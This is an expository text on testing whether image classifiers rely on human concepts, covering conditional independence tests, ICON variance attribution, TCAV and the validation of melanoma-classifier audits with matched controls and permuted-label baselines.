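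In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) doubt that hidden digits explain why popular tests fail so often. They attribute the failures mainly to errors in estimating how the variables depend on C. In one comparison, the Type I error rate was 0.21 when the estimation errors affected the same coordinate as the dependence, and 0.10 when they affected a different one.

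### What the remedies assume

The conditional randomization test assumes that the tester knows the distribution of the concept given the others. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, resample a feature and check whether a trained model then predicts the outcome worse. They acknowledge that the theorem still applies, since their test needs a reasonable approximation to the conditional distribution. As a safeguard, they fit the sampler to several resampled versions of the data and use the differences between the fits to weight each comparison pessimistically. This makes false findings less likely but reduces power.

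Samplers based on large pretrained models are convenient, but they too are approximations. Salem used TabPFN, a model pretrained on synthetic tables. In the linear simulation with the near-copy, 2 of 20 tests gave false findings, a Type I error of 10% instead of the intended 5%. Salem attributes the excess to an imperfect sampler, but with so few tests it could easily be chance.

Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, give a bound on the harm a wrong distribution can do. It applies to a variant of the test that reshuffles observed values instead of drawing new ones:

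Type I error ≤ α + E[d].

Here d is the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions for the whole sample, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Small errors can add up across the sample. If the distance is 0.0001 for each of 1,000 photographs, d can be as large as 0.1, and the bound for a 5% test rises to 15%.

Like He and Sutherland's test, Shah and Peters' own remedy, the generalised covariance measure, replaces the sampler with two regressions. For the hull, it works as follows:

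1. Predict each photograph's boat score from the concepts held fixed.
2. Predict its hull score from the same concepts.
3. Multiply the two prediction errors to get a product Rᵢ for each photograph.
4. Compute T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R), and reject at the 5% level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If the hull adds nothing, the products average about zero. Rane and colleagues used this test on their brain scans, using random forests for the regressions. The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n.

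Suppose both regressions miss the same curved effect of the sky score, so that each is typically off by 0.1, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1. The products then average 0.01 instead of zero. The Type I error rate would be about 6% with 1,000 photographs, 17% with 10,000 and 89% with 100,000. Because the error rate rises with sample size, a tester with a very large sample needs more accurate regressions.

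Testing whether the prediction errors are independent, rather than uncorrelated, can reject a true null hypothesis. In an example from Shah and Peters, C makes both A and B more variable without linking them in any other way. Their errors then tend to be large at the same time, so the errors are dependent even though A and B are independent given C.

A third remedy is to assume that the distributions of the variables change smoothly with the concepts held fixed. If photographs with similar sky and water scores also have similar distributions of boat and hull scores, the tester can shuffle hull scores among those photographs. *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks* (2024) describes such smoothness assumptions as common, but questions them when the variable held fixed is an image or a text. They are easier to defend for a short list of concept scores,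 although photographs with similar scores for every concept become rarer as the list grows.

### Testing images through their embeddings

Simnacher and colleagues test whether an image carries information about a numerical outcome, such as a personality score, beyond what other variables provide. They first turn the image into an embedding, then apply an existing conditional independence test to the embedding. The procedure is valid if that test is valid and the embedding was not learned from the outcomes in the test sample. The network that produces the embedding can be trained on other data, or on the same images without their outcomes. If a tester fine-tunes the network on the outcomes and then tests the same images, the embedding may capture chance patterns that lead the test to detect a dependence that does not exist.

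The tests aren't useful for a classifier's score, because the image completely determines the score. But a tester could apply them to the concept labels to check whether the photographs contain any information about the hull once water, sky and horizon are known.

In simulations with brain scans, Simnacher and colleagues varied the sample size from 145 to 10,000 and repeated each setting 200 times.

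| Test applied to the embedding | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel test (RCoT) | too high up to 1,100 scans, slightly too high in some larger samples | among the highest in large samples |
| Nearest neighbours (CMIknn) | controlled | high with one embedding, close to none with another |
| Decision trees (FCIT) | controlled | low |
| Linear model (Wald test) | too high above 1,475 scans if the other variables have nonlinear effects | high |

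CMIknn took about 37 minutes for a single run with 1,100 scans, so the researchers did not use it on larger samples. The choice of embedding strongly affected power but hardly affected the Type I error. A test may therefore fail to reject the null hypothesis only because the embedding left out the relevant detail. The same caveat applies to their study of personality and brain structure, which confirmed earlier null results with about 9,000 healthy people, compared with 1,107 in the largest previous replication.

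### How ICON divides a layer's variance

A test can show that a concept adds something without showing how much. ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, measures what share of the variance in a layer belongs to each concept, to the outcome and to neither. The outcome is the correct label or value. The method has five steps:

1. Put all the concepts, the outcome and the layer's units on a common scale.
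2. Find the weighted sum of concepts and outcome and the weighted sum of units that have the largest covariance. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. Subtract what this pair accounts for and look for another, stopping when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. Use regression to measure how much of the layer's variance the concepts and the outcome explain through each pair.
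5. Divide that amount among them, starting with the variable that has the largest weight. Each later variable gets only what it adds to the earlier ones.

The shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

The last step divides credit among correlated concepts. Suppose a pair's sum of units correlates 0.90 with water and 0.89 with the hull, and the correlation between water and hull is 0.98. Water and hull together explain 81.2% of the sum's variance, and the table shows how four rules would divide that percentage between them.

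| Rule | Water | Hull |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest first (ICON) | 81.0% | 0.2% |
| Hull first | 2.0% | 79.2% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 41.5% | 39.7% |
| Only what each adds to the other (partial R²) | 2.0% | 0.2% |

All four rows describe the same data. Rane and colleagues say that shared variance doesn't belong to any one variable, and that giving it to the strongest is a convention they chose to reduce false positives. The convention produces short lists that are easy to follow up. But a reader who sees 81.0% and 0.2% could conclude that the network ignores hulls, even though the two correlations differ by only 0.01. In a small sample, chance could reverse their order, and the hull would then get nearly all the credit.

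Rane and colleagues built a simulated benchmark by generating small images from 16 known attributes and training 90 networks on them. Only 15 of the 100 candidate concepts influenced the images, and many of the others were merely correlated with one of those 15. They found the true importance of each concept by intervening on it. They compared ICON with seven other methods, giving each method 500 images and 30 concepts. The error is the share of importance assigned to the wrong variables, so 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong.

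| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Penultimate | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Inside the network, where a layer has many units, ICON did much better than partial R² from an ordinary regression. At the penultimate layer, partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match ICON. At the output, which is a single number, partial R² was slightly better, so a user who cares only about the final score gains little from ICON.

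ICON's convention of giving shared variance to the stronger concept was usually right on this benchmark, because the 15 concepts that influenced the images were independent of each other and the irrelevant ones had correlations of at most 0.6 with them. The benchmark does not test what happens when two concepts that both matter are strongly correlated.

The researchers also trained ten networks on skin images, adding the rim of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. ICON's importance score for the rim at the output rose from about 0% to 43% across these networks. For the network trained without rims, the score stayed below 1% in the last two layers, however strongly the rim correlated with melanoma in the audit images. The score for a timestamp that was absent from all the training images also stayed below 1%, even when the timestamp's correlation with the rim reached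 0.95. For the same timestamp, scores from one version of the concept-vector method ranged from 0.5% to 11%.

In these last two tests, the researchers assumed that the dark rim's true importance was zero because the networks could not have learned to use it. But a network can still respond to a rim that was absent from its training images. Adding the rim to individual images and comparing the scores with and without it would measure that response directly.

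### Testing a group before its members

If two concepts are nearly redundant, the tester can first check whether they matter as a pair. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* uses CUTTIE, the tree procedure described earlier, to do this for units in a network. It builds the tree from separate data and tests each group given all the units outside it.

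One simulation used pairs of units that responded to DNA patterns with a correlation of 0.9. Even with the smallest sample, 200 sequences, CUTTIE traced the information to almost every pair. Identifying single units reliably took at least 2,000 sequences when the test used the units' activations, and 4,000 when it used relevance scores. Testing groups did not make single units easier to detect, but it gave a useful answer with far fewer sequences. In a network that predicts DNA activity in zebrafish embryos, the procedure selected 112 of 352 units.

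The paper did not test image concepts, but its guarantee requires only a tree fixed in advance and a valid p-value for each group. With 20 concepts and a 5% limit on the chance of any false finding, the threshold would be 0.005 for the pair "hull and water" and 0.0025 for either one alone. If the null hypothesis is rejected for the pair but not for either member, the single tests may lack power, or each member's information may be fully contained in the other. The result is not evidence that both concepts are irrelevant.

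A tree can also handle parts and wholes. The tester groups fur, tail and muzzle instead of listing "dog" alongside them, then tests the group given concepts outside the dog, such as grass and leash. If the group matters, the tester then tests each part given the other two. The tester can build this tree from the meanings of the words, without looking at any data. The group covers only the listed parts, so the test could miss a classifier's reliance on something else, such as the dog's posture.

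### Missing and poorly measured concepts

No method can attribute part of a prediction to a concept that is not on the list. ICON reports how much of the variation in the predictions the listed concepts leave unexplained, which gives a partial warning that concepts may be missing. For the brain-age network, age and 30 other concepts left about 22% unexplained. This remainder may come from missing concepts or from concepts that the network represents nonlinearly, and ICON cannot distinguish between these causes.

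The unexplained share can be small even when a concept is missing from the list, if a listed concept is closely correlated with it. In the example with correlations of 0.90 and 0.89, the unexplained share is 18.8% with both water and hull listed. Without water, it rises only to 20.8%, and the hull receives the other 79.2% of the variance. A tester who had left out water couldn't tell from these numbers that it was missing.

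Measuring a concept badly has a similar effect to leaving it out. Suppose a classifier's score depends only on the true amount of water, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the hull, and noise makes up a fifth of the variance of the measured water score. The correlation between the classifier's score and the hull is still about 0.32 when the measured water score is held fixed, so a conditional test on enough photographs will reject the null hypothesis for the hull. This rejection is not a Type I error, because the hull adds information that the imperfect water score lacks, but concluding that the classifier uses hulls would be wrong. Before trusting such a result, the tester should compare the water scores with careful annotations of some of the images.

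### Reporting concepts that the data cannot separate

When a test cannot separate two concepts, the tester should report them as a group and give the number of images in which they differ. For the 1,000 photographs, a report might read: "Hull and water together are associated with the boat score. They differ in only ten photographs, so we cannot say which one matters." If the estimated effect of the hull alone is 0.05, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17. Reporting the interval shows readers that the hull might have no effect or a moderate one. If the report said only "not significant", they might assume there was no effect.

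If the report divides the credit for the prediction between the hull and the water, it should name the rule used and show the result under at least one other rule, since the hull's share can be 0.2% or 79.2% depending on the order in which they are considered. It should also describe the images needed to settle how much each contributes, such as photographs of boats on trailers and of open water, or edited images that remove only the hull or only the water.

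## Checking the test on classifiers with known answers

A test should be checked on classifiers whose answer the tester already knows, because a faulty test can give plausible results. For example, a test that lists features common in melanomas without examining the classifier would report that a melanoma classifier relies on dark pigmentation. That result sounds right because dermatologists look at pigmentation too. A positive control is a classifier trained to depend on one chosen concept, which the test should find. A permuted-label classifier is trained on shuffled labels, so it shows what the test reports when the classifier has learned nothing about the task from training. The lens rims that Rane and colleagues added to skin images and the digit-counting network of Teneggi and Sulam served a similar purpose.

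### Errors in the concept scores

Even a sound test misleads if the concept scores are wrong, so the tester should first compare them with independent labels. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, checked a model that scores seven features of skin lesions on 200 images for which experts at another centre had recorded some of the features. The AUROC was 0.84–0.92 for three features but only 0.58, little better than guessing, for distinguishing an atypical pigment network (the mesh of brown lines in a mole) from a typical one. The experts had not recorded pigmentation or blood vessels, which both matter a great deal in the study, so the scores for those two features could not be checked against outside labels.

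Accuracy can also vary with the measuring method. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) compared a method based on segmentation with one based on a vision-language model. The segmentation method was more faithful for lesions in several datasets, and the vision-language method was more consistent for blood vessels. The paper recommends auditing each concept separately.

Concept scores and vectors also depend on the images used to obtain them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier twice, using two datasets with labelled objects, ADE20K and Pascal. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. For corn fields, only the Pascal explanation included "dog". Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images.

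The two datasets also gave different concept activation vectors. For 32 concepts, the vectors detected the concept well in their own dataset, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20K and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were almost orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the classifier's training data.

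They also found that many concepts were harder to detect than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a scale where higher is better, a bathroom detector scored 43.3, a toilet detector 39.9 and a shower detector 18.8. They conclude that such explanations may be wrong, because a network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by their showers if showers are harder to recognise than bathrooms. The argument is not decisive, since a network could use partial evidence of a shower without detecting showers reliably. People also miss concepts, and in a study with 125 participants, they recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 entries, but only 57% when it had 32.

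A different error arises when a tester uses software to find the concepts. A sparse autoencoder describes the embedding of each image patch as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) shows that it often splits one object among several features, so the map of a "staircase" feature has holes where other features are active instead. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which treats patches as independent. Shuffling the patches of an image would leave the objective unchanged, so training does not favor features that cover a whole object.

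Their remedy encourages neighbouring patches to share features. They measured how well the best single feature detects each kind of object, as a percentage of what a supervised detector achieves. For one common type of autoencoder, this rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, and a measure of how well the features follow object outlines rose from 15.5 to 25.9. However, the autoencoder reconstructed the embeddings less accurately, mainly losing fine detail. Even with this remedy, a tester who removes one "staircase" feature may leave much of the staircase in the embedding and wrongly conclude that staircases don't contribute to the prediction.

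### Planted signals

The simplest positive control uses a signal that the researcher adds to the training images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays sorted into five age groups. In one version of the hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image in the pre-puberty group, so the tag revealed the label. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background.

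They then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcut, using the spurious score:

P(prediction with the tag = tagged class | prediction without the tag ≠ tagged class).

A classifier counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85. It counted as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The table shows how closely heatmaps for images with a tag matched an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and two unrelated photographs typically score below 0.005.

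| Heatmap method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag even when the classifier ignored it. For dogs, the gradient heatmap matched the ideal better for the normal classifier than for the one that relied on the tag. The tag-reliant classifier's heatmap would therefore be poor evidence of a shortcut, although it would convince someone who saw it alone.

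TCAV, which measures a classifier's sensitivity along a concept vector, did better. It detected the tag and the stripes without falsely flagging normal classifiers, but it missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. It also requires the tester to suspect the right concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between normal classifiers and those with a shortcut.

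They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three types of explanation tested. Telling participants about possible shortcuts lowered the median to 2 for those who saw TCAV results, the only group that rejected the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

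### Does the vector point at the planted signal?

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) used planted signals to check the concept vectors themselves. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and randomized all other parts. Because they could produce the same image with and without the signal, they could subtract one embedding from the other to get the signal's true direction.

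In the network they examined most closely, the difference between the mean embeddings was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier were, in every layer and for all three datasets. But the linear classifier was better at separating images with the signal from images without it.

An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. The concept changes only the first coordinate, so its true direction is (1, 0). Shared noise with variance 1 moves both coordinates by the same amount, and each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 0.2. A linear classifier can cancel much of the shared noise by subtracting part of the second coordinate, so its best weights are proportional to (1, −0.83). These weights detect the concept well but point about 40° away from its true direction. The difference of means stays close to (1, 0) because the noise averages out.

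This seems to conflict with Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' finding that the difference of means did worst on new backgrounds. The results probably differ because everything else in the bird images is random and averages out, whereas real photographs of horses tend to include grass. The mean embedding of horse pictures therefore includes grass too, and averaging more pictures doesn't remove it.

Pahde and colleagues also ran TCAV on the birds, where each class must depend on its defining part. They measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5, the value for no influence. The difference of means gave the maximum distance for all three networks, while the linear classifiers did so only for ResNet18. Even the maximum distance may mean little, because every vector tends to score close to 0 or 1 in layers near the output. The distance also ignores the sign, so a score of 0 gets the maximum distance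 even though it would mean that a beak counts against its own class.

Retraining gave stronger evidence. The researchers penalised a network for responding to the timestamp vector, then added a timestamp to every test image. Accuracy should recover if the vector represents the timestamp. It rose from 28% to 69% when the vector came from the difference of means, but only to 36% when it came from the usual linear classifier. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 82% to 80% and 81% respectively. For sticking plasters, which occur naturally in the photographs, accuracy rose from 75% to 79% with the difference of means and 78% with the linear classifier, so the difference of means had only a small advantage on this real artefact.

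### Seven settings for skin lesions

Most concepts, unlike tags and timestamps, have blurry boundaries and often occur together. Rahman and colleagues therefore built controls for features that doctors use to recognise melanoma. They generated images with a diffusion model trained on skin photographs from ISIC 2020. The model's seven settings correspond to a medical checklist: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, blood vessels, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded). ISIC 2020 has no expert labels for these features, so the researchers used a model to label them. They used a second, separately trained labelling model to assess the generated images.

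The first images had unrealistic colours. Between 78.5% and 84.8% of them fell outside the range that covers 99% of real images. The average colour of the random noise from which generation starts largely determined the colour of the finished image. Adjusting that noise reduced the share of images outside the range to 6.6–13.3%.

To test a classifier, the researchers raised one setting from 0 to 1 while keeping the noise pattern, the target colour and the other six settings fixed. They measured the average change in the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. They repeated this from four starting points: the feature values of real benign lesions, those of real melanomas, and an artificial extreme version of each.

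Only four settings worked as intended: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression structures. Each raised the second labeller's score for its own feature more than any other setting did. However, raising the pigmentation setting increased the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations and the veil score by 7.2. It still met the criterion because the other settings raised the pigmentation score less. A change in the classifier's output is therefore a response to everything the setting changed, including features other than the intended one.

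### A control that depended on the wrong concept

Before testing any classifier, Rahman and colleagues wrote the criteria for passing into their code. For each positive control, the intended feature had to produce the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of the four starting points. The largest effect on a permuted-label classifier also had to be less than a quarter of the median for the melanoma classifiers.

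The positive controls were classifiers that learned to separate the quarter of training images with the highest score for a feature from the quarter with the lowest. The pigmentation control passed from all four starting points, but the veil control failed from all four, so the test did not meet its own requirement.

The control was faulty. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil score of at least 0.5, and the "high" and "low" groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in blood vessels and −1.12 in pigment network. The classifier could therefore separate the groups more easily by blood vessels and pigment network than by veil. The blood-vessel and pigmentation settings each raised its logit by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil setting. The test had probably described the classifier correctly, although the veil setting was also one of the three that did not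 work as intended.

TCAV passed the same faulty control. Its example pictures came from the same veil scores, so they contained the same unintended differences as the control's training images. Passing was therefore not evidence that TCAV had found the veil.

### Matched controls

The solution was to match the images. The researchers paired each image with a high score for a feature with an image that had a low score for it, similar scores for the other six features and the same melanoma label. They used the standardised mean difference to check the result:

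(mean of the high group − mean of the low group) / standard deviation.

The groups now differed by 2.14–4.17 in the intended feature and by at most 0.158 in any other.

Matching can leave many photographs unused. In the earlier example with 1,000 photographs, 80% of those with a hull also show water, compared with 20% of those without. A classifier trained to detect hulls could reach 80% accuracy by detecting water. Pairing hull photographs with photographs that have no hull but the same water label gives 100 pairs with water and 100 without. Water then no longer helps to detect hulls, but 600 of the 1,000 photographs go unused.

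For each of the four working settings, Rahman and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks and one vision transformer as controls. The generative test identified the intended feature in all 16 controls. But the controls' labels came from the same model that had labelled the generator's training images, so that model's labelling errors could affect both the generator and the controls. They therefore built new controls with the second labeller's scores. Regression structures had only 37 pairs, fewer than the minimum of 50 they had set, so they counted that feature as not passed. The test found the intended feature in all 12 new controls for the other three features.

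| Method | Found with first labels | Found with second labels | Agreement between retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative test | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.88 |
| TCAV, researchers' version | 11 of 16 | not tested | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum library | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0.21 |
| Regression on concept scores | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.98 |

The last column gives the average rank correlation between results for networks that differ only in their random seed.

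The 28 successes cover four features with one set of labels and three with the other. They are not independent, because the four controls for each feature share their training pairs. The two labellers also learned from the same expert-labelled images, so they may share errors. When the researchers checked each set of pairs with the other labeller, some supposedly matched features differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations.

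TCAV failed on five classifiers: all four vision transformers and one of the pigmentation networks. In the last layers of two architectures, every score was exactly 0 or 1, as were 95.8% of the Captum version's scores. The researchers also chose TCAV's example pictures without matching the other features, and better pictures might have helped. The result therefore applies only to the versions of TCAV and the layers tested.

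Regression on concept scores found every target without any intervention, but this was an easy test because the method struggles when concepts occur together, and matching removes most of that correlation. With the second set of labels, the regression also took as inputs the same scores that had defined the controls. On the melanoma classifiers, where features do occur together, regression ranked blood vessels first, whereas the generative test found the strongest response to pigmentation. The high agreement between seeds does not show which result is right.

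### Why shuffled labels still gave significant results

The researchers trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels. The generative test still found a positive and significant effect in 13% of the combinations of classifier, setting and starting point. If these classifiers had not responded to the settings at all, the expected share would have been at most about 2.5%.

The significance test may be right here. Shuffling removes the link between images and labels, but the network's output still depends on the image and may change when the lesion gets darker. With 64 generated sequences of images, even a tiny response can be significant if it is consistent. The test shows that this network responds to the setting, but showing that it learned to do so from melanoma labels would require a comparison with other networks.

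Ranking the settings did not solve the problem either. Pigmentation had the largest effect in 11 of the 18 classifiers, and four of them would have met the pass rule as pigmentation controls.

The size of the effect can also be misleading, because some classifiers have a much wider range of outputs than others. The largest effect for the original permuted-label classifier was 0.091, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. The ratio was 0.023, far below the limit of 0.25. But the permuted-label classifier's logits had a standard deviation of only 0.12 on real images, compared with 2.1–3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. After dividing each classifier's effects by its own standard deviation, the ratio was 0.47, which is above the limit.

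To compare controls with permuted-label classifiers, Rahman and colleagues used the standardised margin:

(effect of the intended setting − largest effect of any other setting) / standard deviation of the logits on real images.

Three pigmentation controls had effects of only 0.3–0.9, but their outputs also varied little, so their margins were 0.63–0.99. All eight pigment-network controls, all eight blood-vessel controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls had higher margins than every permuted-label classifier. The four regression-structure controls had margins between −0.06 and 0.04. They had passed the original rule, but another setting had almost the same effect or a slightly larger one. The researchers chose the margin as a measure after seeing the earlier results, so it needs to be confirmed on new controls.

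Raising the pigmentation setting increased the logit in all 15 melanoma classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by 3.12 on average, which would raise a predicted probability of 10% to about 72%. Raising the setting had a similar effect on all six classifiers trained on another dataset, HAM10000. In standardised units, the effect averaged 1.01 for the six original ISIC 2020 classifiers and 0.23 for the permuted-label classifiers, whose 95th percentile was 0.88. The effect of regression structures also exceeded the 95th percentile for permuted-label classifiers, but it was clear in only one of the six HAM10000 classifiers.

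Changing the blood-vessel setting had little overall effect, but it also changed other features. The researchers used a regression to divide the change in the logit among the measured changes in the image. In the six original classifiers, the change in blood vessels contributed between 0.40 and 1.25, while reductions in other features contributed between −0.12 and −0.77. This suggests that the unintended changes hid part of a real response to blood vessels. The same analysis identified the target in 26 of the 28 matched controls, but it explained only 10–29% of the variance in the melanoma classifiers.

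### A procedure for checking a concept test

A tester can apply the same checks to any of the methods for testing concepts:

1. Fix the pass rule before running the test, including the minimum number of training pairs and what happens to concepts that fall short. Rahman and colleagues printed a digital fingerprint of their later rules before each run. A fingerprint shows that the text has not changed since, but only an outside registry can prove when someone wrote it.
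2. Match the controls on the other concepts and report the remaining differences. Check on new images that each control has learned its label, and use planted signals where possible to measure its reliance directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the spurious score.
3. Build another set of controls with labels from a second evaluator, preferably expert annotators or a model trained on different images. Check each set of pairs with both sets of labels.
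4. Train several permuted-label classifiers for each architecture, and compare standardised effects. With 18 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19 ≈ 0.053. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99.
5. Retrain the classifiers with different random seeds. In the melanoma study, the pigmentation effect had a standard deviation of 0.73 between seeds, about as large as the margin of error from the generated images (0.72). A confidence interval based on one network would have left out much of the uncertainty.
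6. Report every control, including failures and concepts that were not testable. If the melanoma study had reported only its 16 matched controls, readers would not have known that the first test failed, or that a badly built control can make a working test look broken.
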